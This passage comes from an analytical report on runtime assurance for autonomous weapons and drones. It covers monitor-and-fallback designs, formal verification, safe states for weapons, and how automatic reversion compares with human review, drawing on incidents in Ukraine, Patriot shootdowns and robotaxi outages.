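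Checks on the data help, but an enemy can design an attack to pass them. Suppose the monitor predicts the drone's position each second from its last accepted position and its speed, and rejects any reading more than 5 meters from that prediction. A false signal that drifts by 1 meter per second would pass every check, yet after ten minutes the drone would be 600 meters from its calculated position. The reachable-set methods have the same weakness, because their guarantee covers only errors within the stated bounds and an enemy has no reason to stay within them.

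Spoofing also undermines the calculation in the table above. Engineers can estimate how often random faults affect both the controller and the monitor, but an enemy will look for a false signal that affects both every time. A monitor that compares satellite positions with an inertial unit, which measures the drone's own movement, is harder to spoof because no radio signal can alter the inertial readings. But inertial units drift, so the monitor has to tolerate some disagreement, and a spoofer who shifts the false position slowly can stay within that tolerance.

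The monitor and switch can become targets for attack. Hobbs and colleagues warn that adding runtime assurance can increase a system's "attack surface", the number of places where an intruder could interfere. The switch is an especially attractive target because it can override every other controller on board.

### Proving that the switch works

Engineers who rely on a monitor to check the controller need a reason to trust the monitor. If they add a second monitor to check the first, they need a reason to trust that one too. Hobbs and colleagues note that supporters of Simplex instead favor switching logic simple enough to verify directly.

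In 2024, researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center did this with PVS, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, proved a general rule that leaves the primary controller as a black box. The rule uses a "handover condition", a property that the machine must have when the fallback takes over. The system stays safe if engineers can prove three things:

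1. The machine starts in a safe state, and either the monitor permits the primary controller to operate or the handover condition holds.
2. From any safe state, the primary controller cannot break the safety limit between one check and the next. If the monitor then withdraws its permission, the handover condition holds.
3. Whenever the handover condition holds, the fallback can run for any length of time without breaking the safety limit.

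A system that automatically returns control to the primary controller also needs a proof that whenever the fallback's monitor allows the fallback to stop, the primary controller's monitor allows the primary controller to resume.

The rule allows for the time between checks, when the monitor might miss something. In one example, two drones fly toward each other and the fallback moves one of them sideways. They must always stay more than a distance D apart, either along their path or across it. If each flies at no more than V, the fallback can accelerate sideways at A, and the monitor checks at least every τ seconds, then the fallback must take over unless the drones are farther apart than

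D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A))

The square root is the time the drone needs to move D to the side, and 2V is the fastest the two can approach each other. With D at 50 meters, V at 20 meters per second and A at 4 meters per second squared, the drone needs 5 seconds to get out of the way. The fallback must take over at 254 meters if the monitor checks ten times a second, or at 290 meters if it checks once a second.

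The proof assumes that the other drone flies straight. If that drone dodges to the same side, the formula does not guarantee any separation. PVS can confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumption, but checking whether the assumption is true requires knowledge of the other drone.

In another example, one drone follows a second and slows down if it gets too close. Slagel and colleagues report that the proof revealed that the design is safe only if the time between checks stays within a limit. However, their printed formula for the following distance appears to contain an error, because it allows a smaller gap when checks are less frequent. Suppose the drones' speeds range from 10 to 20 meters per second, the follower can slow by 2 meters per second every second, and the checks are three seconds apart. The formula requires 16 meters beyond the minimum spacing, but the follower could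 close 55 meters before it matched the leader's speed. The mistake may be only in the printed version, since PVS checks proof files and not the article about them, but anyone building the system from the article would still get it wrong.

Proofs like these can be part of the evidence for certifying an aircraft. The standards organization ASTM International published its first standard for runtime assurance, F3269, in 2017. It covered keeping uncrewed aircraft within safe flight bounds when they contain "complex functions", which include software that engineers cannot verify by traditional methods. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this edition was based on Simplex and discussed designs with several fallbacks, while a second edition in 2021 allowed for other designs, such as those that correct commands instead of replacing them. They see such standards as a near-term route to certifying aircraft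 with advanced controllers. Slagel and colleagues note that NASA has also published guidance.

The 2017 edition's title refers to "flight behavior", and the hazards in Hobbs and colleagues' account of it are the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones. A drone could avoid all three and still attack the wrong vehicle.

### When to do without it

Runtime assurance adds cost, parts that can fail, and evidence that engineers have to produce. Hobbs and colleagues advise against it if a simple controller could do the job, if ordinary simulation and testing give enough confidence, or if engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively. They also consider it unnecessary when a failure would endanger neither safety nor the mission. It may be appropriate when the system is critical, only a complex controller can do the job, and nobody can certify that controller by the usual methods.

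An armed drone flown by a neural network could easily meet all three of those conditions. Meeting them shows that the drone needs protection, but not that a suitable fallback exists. Cruise's engineers also needed a fallback, and the maneuver they chose was safe only if nobody was under the car.

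## Is there a safe state for a weapon to fall back to?

A Simplex system needs a safety limit that software can compute and a recovery that keeps the machine within it. On the F-16, the limit is the ground and the recovery is a climb. An autonomous weapon could use the same protection to avoid crashing, but people fear most that it will attack the wrong target. To prevent that, the limit would have to separate lawful attacks from unlawful ones, and the recovery would usually be to hold fire.

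### Limits that software can compute

Several useful limits on an attack depend only on quantities that instruments measure or a counter stores. The table shows how an engineer might write each limit as a function that must stay at or above zero.

| Limit | Function | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Distance from the predicted impact point to the edge of the permitted area, negative outside it | Who is in the area |
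| Time | Minutes allowed minus minutes since launch | What changes before the time runs out |
| Altitude | Altitude minus the minimum | What the drone attacks |
| Fuel | Fuel on board minus fuel needed to get home | Whether the route home is safe |
| Shots | Shots allowed minus shots fired | Whether any of the shots is justified |
| Protected sites | Distance from the predicted impact point to the nearest listed site, minus the weapon's damage radius | People sheltering in places not on the list |

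To enforce the area and protected-site limits, the monitor has to predict where the weapon will land. If a drone flying level at 40 meters per second drops an unguided bomb from 150 meters, the bomb falls for about 5.5 seconds and, ignoring air resistance, lands about 220 meters ahead of the release point. A drone well inside its permitted area could therefore bomb something outside it. But the calculation is standard, and engineers can test it on a range.

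Limits on firing are in one way easier to enforce than limits on flight. Software can refuse the command to fire at any point before the weapon fires, so the safe set for a limit on firing is as large as the constraint set. This advantage ends when the weapon is released, and it doesn't help much with a drone that is itself the weapon.

### Limits that nobody knows how to write

The laws of war depend on different kinds of facts. They protect civilians who are not taking a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. The proportionality rule also prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with their expected military advantage.

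A monitor has only sensor readings to go on. Suppose a drone's camera records two men carrying rifles along a track at dusk, one a soldier and the other a farmer guarding his animals. If their images are identical, any monitor relying on those images must classify both men the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them. A better camera might distinguish these two men, but a proof that the monitor is always right would have to show that its sensors could distinguish every such pair.

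Surrender is even harder because it can happen after the software has classified someone. A soldier may drop his rifle when the drone is already diving. A man lying still may be badly wounded or taking aim.

Part of the proportionality judgment depends on the target's military value, which the drone's sensors don't measure. Destroying a bridge may be worth a great deal an hour before an enemy column reaches it and very little the next day. A commander could enter a value for the bridge before launch, but that estimate might be out of date by the time the software uses it.

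Learned systems classify objects by their appearance. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, lists "river," "military truck" and "person" among the categories that developers can train a drone to find. But being a civilian is a legal status, which a person's appearance may not reveal.

A network could still estimate the probability that someone is a fighter, and a monitor could block the attack if the estimate fell below 95%. Engineers could fully verify that the monitor enforces this threshold, but that would not show that 95% of the people it approves as targets are fighters. That depends on whether the battlefield resembles the conditions in which they measured the network's accuracy.

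### How much the simple limits can prevent

A filter can be worth having even if it misses some wrongful attacks. An area limit, for example, can keep a weapon where civilians are unlikely to be, even though it does not identify them. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, judged that militaries could probably already use autonomous weapons lawfully against military vehicles in places without civilians, such as undersea, if they restricted the weapons enough in time and space. A person would decide before launch that the area contains no civilians, and the software would keep the weapon inside it.

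The time limit matters because the person's decision goes out of date. Suppose civilian vehicles enter an area at random, once every two hours on average. The chance that at least one arrives is about 8% in the first ten minutes and 95% over six hours. A monitor that locks the weapon after ten minutes would prevent most of those encounters without needing to detect vehicles.

A limit on shots caps the harm from a mistake that nobody notices in time. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system could do before a person corrects it. In his most extreme case, an autonomous weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. If a drone carries six missiles, a limit of one per flight cuts the worst case from six wrongful strikes to one. But Scharre also warns that weapons of the same type may all have the same fault. If they do, a hundred drones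 limited to one shot each could still carry out a hundred wrongful strikes.

These limits could well prevent more wrongful attacks than an unreliable attempt to recognize civilians would. But they guarantee only the place, the time and the number of shots, not the choice of target.

### The ethical governor

In 2009 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and two colleagues described a filter that would go further and apply the laws of war directly. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that James Watt used to regulate steam engines. It sits between the software that chooses a robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out, and it checks each lethal command in four steps:

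1. It turns sensor data, mission data and maps into statements such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark."
2. It compares the statements with a list of prohibitions, taken from the laws of war and the orders for the mission. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
3. It checks whether the orders require an attack on this kind of target. If they don't, it blocks the attack.
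4. Starting with the most effective weapon, it searches for the release point that would do the least harm to people and buildings nearby. If the harm is still too great for the target's importance, it tries a less effective weapon, and it blocks the attack if none is acceptable.

When the governor blocks an attack, the robot continues its mission without firing. The governor alerts the operator and reports the reason to the robot's planning software, which can look for another course of action.

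The fourth step is an attempt to compute proportionality. The prototype used a table that graded the target's importance from 1 to 5 and the expected harm to bystanders as none, low, medium or high. It allowed no harm for a target of importance 1 and any level of harm for a target of importance 5. Arkin's team described the values as purely hypothetical. The software can look up an answer in the table, but people still have to decide how important a target is and how many deaths count as "low."

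The team tested the governor on a simulated uncrewed aircraft armed with missiles and 500-pound bombs. The aircraft's main software was set to attack any enemy forces it identified. In one test, it found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside the area where it was allowed to attack. The governor blocked the strike because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another test, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings and allowed the attack, although the bomb might kill the people in the taxi.

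In both tests, the simulated aircraft had correctly identified the soldiers and the convoy, so the tests show only that the rules worked when the governor received correct facts. Arkin's team called accurate identification a major assumption of the research and expected engineers to achieve it eventually.

The main criticism of the design is that it inherits every perception error. If the aircraft had mistaken a crowd of civilians in an open field for enemy soldiers, no prohibition would have applied, and the governor could have approved the attack. The governor required a minimum confidence in each identification, but a wrong identification made with high confidence would still pass. The main software and the governor also relied on the same perception system, so one error could affect both.

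The cemetery rule is less exposed to this problem because it depends on a map. Even if the aircraft had misidentified the mourners, the governor would still have blocked the strike, as long as the map included the cemetery and the aircraft's position reading was accurate. The governor's most dependable prohibitions are therefore those that a simple distance check could enforce.

### Drones that can return

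For a reusable armed drone, holding fire is usually a good fallback. The drone can lock its weapon, circle, fly home and land, and the people it might have attacked by mistake are unharmed.

A drone can't circle indefinitely because it will run out of fuel. If its base is 60 kilometers away and it flies at 30 meters per second, the trip home takes about 33 minutes, so it has to leave while it still has enough fuel for that trip plus a reserve. Its backup set must include the route home and a safe landing. Flying that route also requires navigation, which may have been disabled by the same jamming that made the drone revert to its fallback controller.

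Circling above an enemy is dangerous for the drone. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Ukrainian forces have repeatedly shot down the Orion, a Russian drone with no meaningful way to protect itself. A drone flying a fixed circle would be an even easier target, and if it were shot down, its weapons would fall with it. A designer should therefore put the circle over empty ground where possible.

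Losing a drone is still better than killing civilians to save it. Arkin argued that self-defense could never justify a robot killing civilians, but left open the possibility that a robot might use force to defend soldiers under attack. Holding fire may not be safe for those soldiers. If a platoon is relying on the drone to stop an assault, the drone's return to base could get soldiers killed. Otherwise, an unnecessary reversion usually results in a missed target.

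### Drones that cannot return

A one-way attack drone carries its warhead into the target. It has no landing site, so every flight ends in a crash or an explosion. A fallback controller can only influence where the drone comes down and whether the warhead explodes. It could steer the drone to empty ground, disarm the warhead or set it off early.

Each of these options takes time. Suppose a drone approaching its target at 40 meters per second has to miss by 50 meters and can accelerate sideways at 10 meters per second squared. The formula used earlier for one drone avoiding another, √(2D/A), gives about 3.2 seconds, during which the drone travels almost 130 meters. A missile flying at 300 meters per second that can accelerate sideways at 50 meters per second squared needs only 1.4 seconds, but travels more than 420 meters. Once a weapon is closer to its target than the distance it travels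 in that time, turning away cannot move the explosion far enough.

Turning away in time also moves the danger somewhere else, so the fallback needs an empty place within range. CSIS gives a range of about 30 to 40 kilometers for the Molniya-1, a small Russian one-way drone. If its software detected a problem after 35 kilometers, the drone might have only 5 kilometers left to reach an empty field, and over a city there may not be one that close.

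Destroying the drone in the air does not remove the danger either. PBS's *Russia blasts Zaporizhzhia with glide bombs while Ukrainian drones kill 9* (2026) reports a Russian regional governor's statement that debris from Ukrainian drones killed six people and wounded 40 in a small town on the Black Sea. Whatever brought those drones down, debris from a drone that destroys itself could be just as deadly. Disarming the warhead avoids the blast but leaves explosives on the ground for someone to find.

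An abort can therefore protect the people at the target if it comes early enough, but it is safe for everyone else only if the drone can reach empty ground. In the last seconds, the weapon may have no safe state. Ordinary artillery shells have none once fired, which is one reason some people favor smarter weapons. Kramer reports that some experts argue future weapons should be required to have AI, because a weapon that can see and make decisions before it strikes is safer than one that just falls.

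### Which kind is in use in Ukraine

The best-documented case of a drone selecting its own target in Ukraine involves a one-way drone. On July 6, 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Kramer reports that Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage concluded that operators had programmed it to fly to that station. Once it was close, the drone selected its exact target itself, most likely propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says that the drone failed to maneuver around a nearby building and exploded there.

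Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence. The drone flew in a group of about six. None of them transmitted radio signals, and they had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Investigators found small Nvidia computers in the wreckage. The one from the Zaporizhzhia strike held terrain images and code that, investigators said, showed what kinds of targets the drone could recognize. A drone flying to preset coordinates could also lack antennas, so the code is the more important evidence. The findings come from one side in the war, but reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model.

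The drone had no radio link, so nobody could have called it off, and any fallback had to be on board. It broke a limit that is easy to measure, its distance from a wall. An automatic system like the F-16's, adapted to avoid buildings, might have steered it clear. The drone would then have continued toward the propane tanks, where an explosion could have killed more people. Verifying a weapon's flight can therefore make it more dependable without making it safer for the people it attacks.

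Limiting where the drone could attack would not have helped either, because its operators had sent it to the gas station. Kramer, citing local air defense officials, writes that Russia has been aiming its experimental drones at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, observes that the operators in Zaporizhzhia "selected a target category, not a victim." Software can enforce the limits that operators set, but it can't protect people from operators who choose a civilian target.

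Russia had used such weapons before the July attack. CSIS had already concluded that Russia had likely fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, and had continued to develop it despite civilian casualties. Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told Kramer that the Zaporizhzhia attack would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind. Both statements can be true if the earlier casualties were injuries, or if nobody had documented the deaths.

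Ukraine has also tested drones that select their own targets. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes what it treats as an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. In Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy says the operators had no connection to the drones and no video, and that "Everything it sees will be killed." If his account is accurate, only the choice of area protected civilians, and nothing would have protected a soldier who tried to surrender.

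More recently, Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defense minister, said that Ukraine had carried out test strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea using a drone with no radio link to a pilot. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* reports that the drone selects its own targets but that Ukraine had not mass-produced it.

People still choose the targets for most drones in the war in Ukraine. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukraine's AI systems typically do not find, select and attack targets entirely on their own. According to Meduza, both sides have used machine vision at scale only in the final stage of an attack, to lock onto a target that an operator has already chosen. The software therefore takes over when little time is left for an abort to work.

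### Defenses that hold their fire

Some autonomous weapons exist to stop other weapons. Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, points out that the US military has for decades had defenses that use lethal force autonomously. His examples are Phalanx, a gun that protects ships from missiles, and C-RAM, which protects bases from rockets, artillery and mortars.

If a defense of this kind stops firing, the missile keeps coming. Suppose a ship's gun can reach 1.5 kilometers and a missile is approaching at 300 meters per second. The gun has five seconds to hit it. Holding fire for those five seconds as a fallback is irreversible, and so is firing.

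A missile defense must stop incoming missiles without shooting down friendly or civilian aircraft. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft by mistake. Holding fire avoids that error, while firing gives the best chance of stopping a missile. Neither is a safe fallback in every case, because the right response depends on what the approaching object is.

A rough calculation shows that whether it is safer to fire depends heavily on what the object might be. Suppose it is either a missile that would kill 30 sailors or a friendly jet carrying two people, and the defense is equally likely to hit either. If the only aim is to minimize deaths, firing is better whenever the chance that the object is a missile exceeds 2/(2 + 30), or about 6%. If the alternative is an airliner with 150 people on board, firing is better only when that chance exceeds 150/(150 + 30), or about 83%. At 50%,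 the safer choice is to fire in the first case and hold fire in the second, so a fixed fallback can't be right in both. The software may also be reverting to its fallback because it can no longer identify the object.

Holding fire is safe for the people in any aircraft overhead, but it may be fatal for the people an air defense is meant to protect. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 8, 2026* (2026) reports that Russia had recently caused significant damage with relatively small numbers of ballistic missiles because Ukraine had too few interceptors to stop them. The cause was a shortage rather than a software halt, but a halt that kept interceptors from firing would also leave people unprotected.

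Attacking and breaking off carry different risks when the target has nobody on board. Ukraine is deploying interceptor drones against Shaheds, the one-way attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. According to Odessa Journal, the interceptors automate up to 95% of an engagement, but a person selects the target and authorizes the attack. Because a Shahed has no crew to kill, attacking one is less risky than attacking an object that might be a jet, although the wreckage can still hurt people below. If the interceptor breaks off its attack, the Shahed continues toward its target, and the interceptor still has to come down somewhere.

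## How does automatic reversion compare with stopping to ask a human?

Once a weapon has stopped attacking, it can resume when its own checks pass, or it can wait until a person answers. Asking a person takes time and relies on people who may be busy, mistaken or out of radio contact. Driverless taxis also stop and send questions to remote workers, so they provide evidence on delays and queues. The evidence on human judgment comes mostly from air defense and experiments.

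### The cost of waiting

The limit of 4 meters per second for a car 8 meters from a wall assumes that the car brakes at once. Suppose that the car instead sends a question to a person and coasts until the answer arrives. If the answer takes T seconds, a car moving at speed v covers vT meters before it starts to brake and v²/2 meters while braking. Both distances have to fit into 8 meters, so the highest safe speed is

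v = √(T² + 16) − T

| Time until the answer arrives | Highest safe speed at 8 meters |
|---|---|
| No wait, brakes at once | 4 m/s |
| 0.5 seconds | 3.5 m/s |
| 3 seconds | 2 m/s |
| 10 seconds | 0.8 m/s |
| 3 minutes | 0.04 m/s |

The radio link alone can add half a second of delay. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the typical one-way delay between the company's driverless taxis and remote staff at 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on questions to seven companies, gives one company's worst case as 500 milliseconds each way.

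A person usually needs longer than that to decide, though someone already watching can be quick. Scharre recounts a 1999 airstrike in Serbia in which an officer aboard an American F-15E was steering a weapon toward a suspected radar, using a camera in the weapon's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple. Nine seconds later, the officer diverted the weapon into an empty field. By contrast, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which partly melted down in 1979, took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve had stuck open. The control room had about 2,000 alarms, and the valve's indicator light had failed.

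However, the car doesn't have to coast while it waits. If it brakes before asking, it can approach at 4 meters per second whether the answer takes three seconds or three hours, and a longer wait delays the car without making it less safe. But something has to apply the brakes, so a human halt also needs a fallback controller. A rule that a weapon must "stop and wait for a human" is incomplete until engineers have specified how the weapon will wait and shown that it can do so safely.

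A reusable drone can circle while it waits, though this burns some fuel. A one-way drone flying at 40 meters per second would use up more than 7 kilometers of its range during a three-minute review, a large part of the 30 to 40 kilometers a small Molniya can fly. The ship's gun with five seconds to hit a missile has no time for a review.

### When many weapons stop at once

How long a weapon waits also depends on how many others are waiting. Suppose a military operates 200 drones, each drone stops for an anomaly once an hour, and a person needs three minutes to review each case. The reviews would take 600 minutes of work every hour, enough to keep ten reviewers constantly busy.

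Ten reviewers would not be enough in practice, because anomalies arrive at uneven intervals. When several came close together, the reviewers would fall behind and have no spare time to catch up. The standard queueing formula, which assumes that arrivals and review times vary at random, gives an average wait of about two minutes with 11 reviewers and about 40 seconds with 12.

Extra staff help much less when one cause stops the whole fleet. If smoke or jamming halts all 200 drones together, ten reviewers can clear only ten at a time, and the last drones wait an hour for an answer. A drone circling at 40 meters per second would fly 144 kilometers in that hour. There is also about a 39% chance that at least one civilian vehicle would arrive below during the wait, assuming the earlier rate of one every two hours, so the reviewer would need a new picture as well as the one the drone sent when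 it stopped.

Driverless taxis in San Francisco had a similar problem on December 20, 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first ask a remote worker for confirmation. The worker sends advice and does not drive the car, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed responses added to congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller.

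Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars waited at intersections. The company suspended its service about 55 minutes later.

Waymo's fleet recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that fit the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Waymo says some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and does not say how many cars were waiting for an answer. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself.

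The waiting cars endangered people elsewhere. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car blocked its way. Another car blocked a fire crew heading to a working fire. Dispatchers also had to wait to report badly placed cars. They made 31 calls to the company's hotline for emergency crews and spent most of that time on hold, including much of one 53-minute call.

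Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Each car followed a cautious rule that works when few cars need help. But requests for help could jump within minutes, faster than the company could add people to answer them. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty for 3,000 cars. If each answer took three minutes, as in the drone example, they could handle at most 1,400 requests an hour, or fewer than one for every two cars. Real answers may be much quicker, but all seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey's office how often their cars need help.

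With automatic reversion, machines don't have to wait for a human, because each carries its own monitor and fallback, so two hundred drones can revert as quickly as one. But they can all stop in bad places, and may need people to get them moving again. On March 31, 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the streets of Wuhan, and police blamed a "system failure," according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some stopped on elevated roads, and Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were trapped for up to two hours.

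Waymo responded to the San Francisco backlog by letting staff mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer questions. A military could similarly let one officer decide that the smoke is harmless and release all 200 drones together. This would end the queue, but a mistake by the officer would affect every drone.

### When people trust the machine too much

Stopping to ask a human is worth the delay if that person makes better decisions than the software would. People were involved both times the US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down a friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and their involvement did not prevent the mistakes.

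On March 24, a Patriot battery's software misidentified a British Tornado jet as a radar-homing missile. A separate system for identifying friendly aircraft should have caught the error, but a Pentagon advisory panel quoted by Scharre found that it "performed very poorly" and that exercises had already exposed the weakness. The battery could not fire without a person's approval. The operator accepted the software's identification and approved the shot, which killed the Tornado's two crew members. An Army investigation criticized a culture of "trusting the system without question."

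After that, the Army kept its Patriots on standby so that they could not fire automatically. On April 2, a battery displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery from standby to ready to prepare for an engagement. But the battery was in automatic firing mode, so switching it to ready made it fire. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18, for reasons that investigators could not fully explain, and killed the pilot.

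In the second shootdown, the standby order was a halt, and the operator ended it without realizing what the weapon would do next. A person can therefore decide to release a weapon and still not control the result. For re-authorization to work, the operator has to know what the weapon has detected, how reliable that information is, and what will happen when they press the button.

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. They identified an aircraft under time pressure, received sometimes incorrect advice from what they were told was either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

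People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among those who knew the most. If the same pattern holds for weapon operators, a short introductory course could make them worse reviewers than no training would.

The participants were members of the public, and soldiers may behave differently. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same test on 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public. They switched more often when told that the adviser was thoroughly tested (8.5% of cases) than when told it was still in testing (4.6%), while the public switched about equally often either way.

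This is encouraging, but the cadets were also better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, about what guessing would achieve. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so the difference in switching may partly reflect skill rather than resistance to automation bias. The cadets were also answering a survey of about 12 minutes, with no lives at stake.

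Better machines may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's review, which found that people make more errors of this kind when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and the law student Carolyn Sharp argue that people will hesitate to override an autonomous weapon because they doubt their own judgment, and more so as the weapons improve. They want militaries to encourage justified overrides, but they also want people to answer for unjustified ones, which could easily add to the hesitation.

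A human halt reduces one part of this problem because the weapon stays stopped while the person hesitates, whereas a weapon that is already attacking under human supervision continues its attack. The remaining danger is that the person approves too readily, especially if nearly every halt is a false alarm. If only one halt in 100 involves a wrong target, a reviewer who approves everything without looking will be right 99% of the time and may not notice the habit until a wrong approval kills someone.

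A person can also give a wrong answer to a simple question. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, that correctly stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. The car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No," and the car drove past while children were boarding, though nobody was hurt.

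The companies had assured Senator Markey's office that their cars would disregard dangerous advice, but this car did not. Designing a car that always does so would be hard, because a car that could reliably detect bad advice would not have needed advice in the first place.

### When people notice what the machine missed

People have also prevented disasters that their software would have allowed. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report an attack to his superiors. He judged that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and reported a malfunction instead. According to Scharre, the satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches.

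Jensen and Sharp point out that the computer had rated its own data as highly reliable, so a monitor that checked only the system's confidence would have let the warning through. A programmer could have written a rule to question any attack of fewer than, say, 50 missiles, but someone would have had to anticipate the need for the rule that Petrov came up with during the alert. It is unclear what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack, so he may not have been the only thing preventing a war.

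Petrov and the F-15E officer who diverted the weapon from the church both used information that their machines lacked. Petrov knew how a nuclear war would probably begin, and the officer recognized a steeple and knew that it marked a church. The Patriot operator who approved the attack on the Tornado accepted the software's identification, so his approval added little independent protection.

Human judgment can fail even when it draws on several sources. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 battle in Afghanistan in which he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching, so he authorized his men to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped him, but he opposes letting machines make such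 decisions in close ground combat, where he argues they cannot judge people's intentions.

People can also reject correct information from a machine. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

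We can't tell from these cases how often people get such decisions right. Petrov is famous because he was right when the stakes were enormous, and nobody counts the ordinary reviews that went well or badly. The Patriot's error rate also depends on what it is measured against. Two of its 11 engagements in the invasion, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties among 60 Patriot batteries, which gave the batteries perhaps millions of chances to make the same mistake.

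Even a mediocre reviewer can be worth having, however. Suppose ten of every 1,000 halts would lead to an attack on the wrong target if the weapon resumed. A reviewer who catches six would let four wrongful attacks through, which is a poor result, but an automatic check of only the drone's position, altitude and fuel would let all ten through. Computers are better at enforcing limits on position or altitude, because they check those faster and more reliably than any person.

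Time pressure reduces whatever advantage people have. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not ensure control as AI shortens the time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A human halt restores some of that time if the weapon can wait safely and the reviewer isn't rushing to clear a queue.

### How far one mistake spreads

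Scharre gives a different reason for keeping people involved, which holds even if they are no more accurate than machines. Weapons with the same software will make the same mistake in the same situation, whereas thousands of people are very unlikely to do so. A person may not prevent the first wrongful attack but can stop the weapons from repeating it hundreds of times.

This matters even when people and monitors are equally accurate on average. Suppose that 100 drones of the same type each mistake a certain kind of bus for a missile launcher. In one design, a different person reviews each attack, with an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving it. In the other, every drone carries an identical monitor, and there is a 10% chance that the monitor's design shares the network's blind spot.

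| | 100 independent reviewers | 100 identical monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrongful attacks | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of none | 0.003% | 90% |
| Chance of more than 20 | Less than 0.1% | 10% |
| Chance of all 100 | Practically zero | 10% |

Monitors and human reviewers allow the same number of wrongful attacks on average. The monitors usually prevent every wrongful attack, but when they fail, they all fail together. A military that feared a massacre or an accidental war would therefore prefer the reviewers.

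The reviewers have another advantage if the attacks happen one after another. News of the attack on the first bus could reach the other reviewers, who would then ground the fleet or refuse to approve more attacks. A drone's monitor would not detect that anything had gone wrong. Scharre notes that the Patriot could not detect that it had shot down a friendly aircraft, so people had to find out and intervene.

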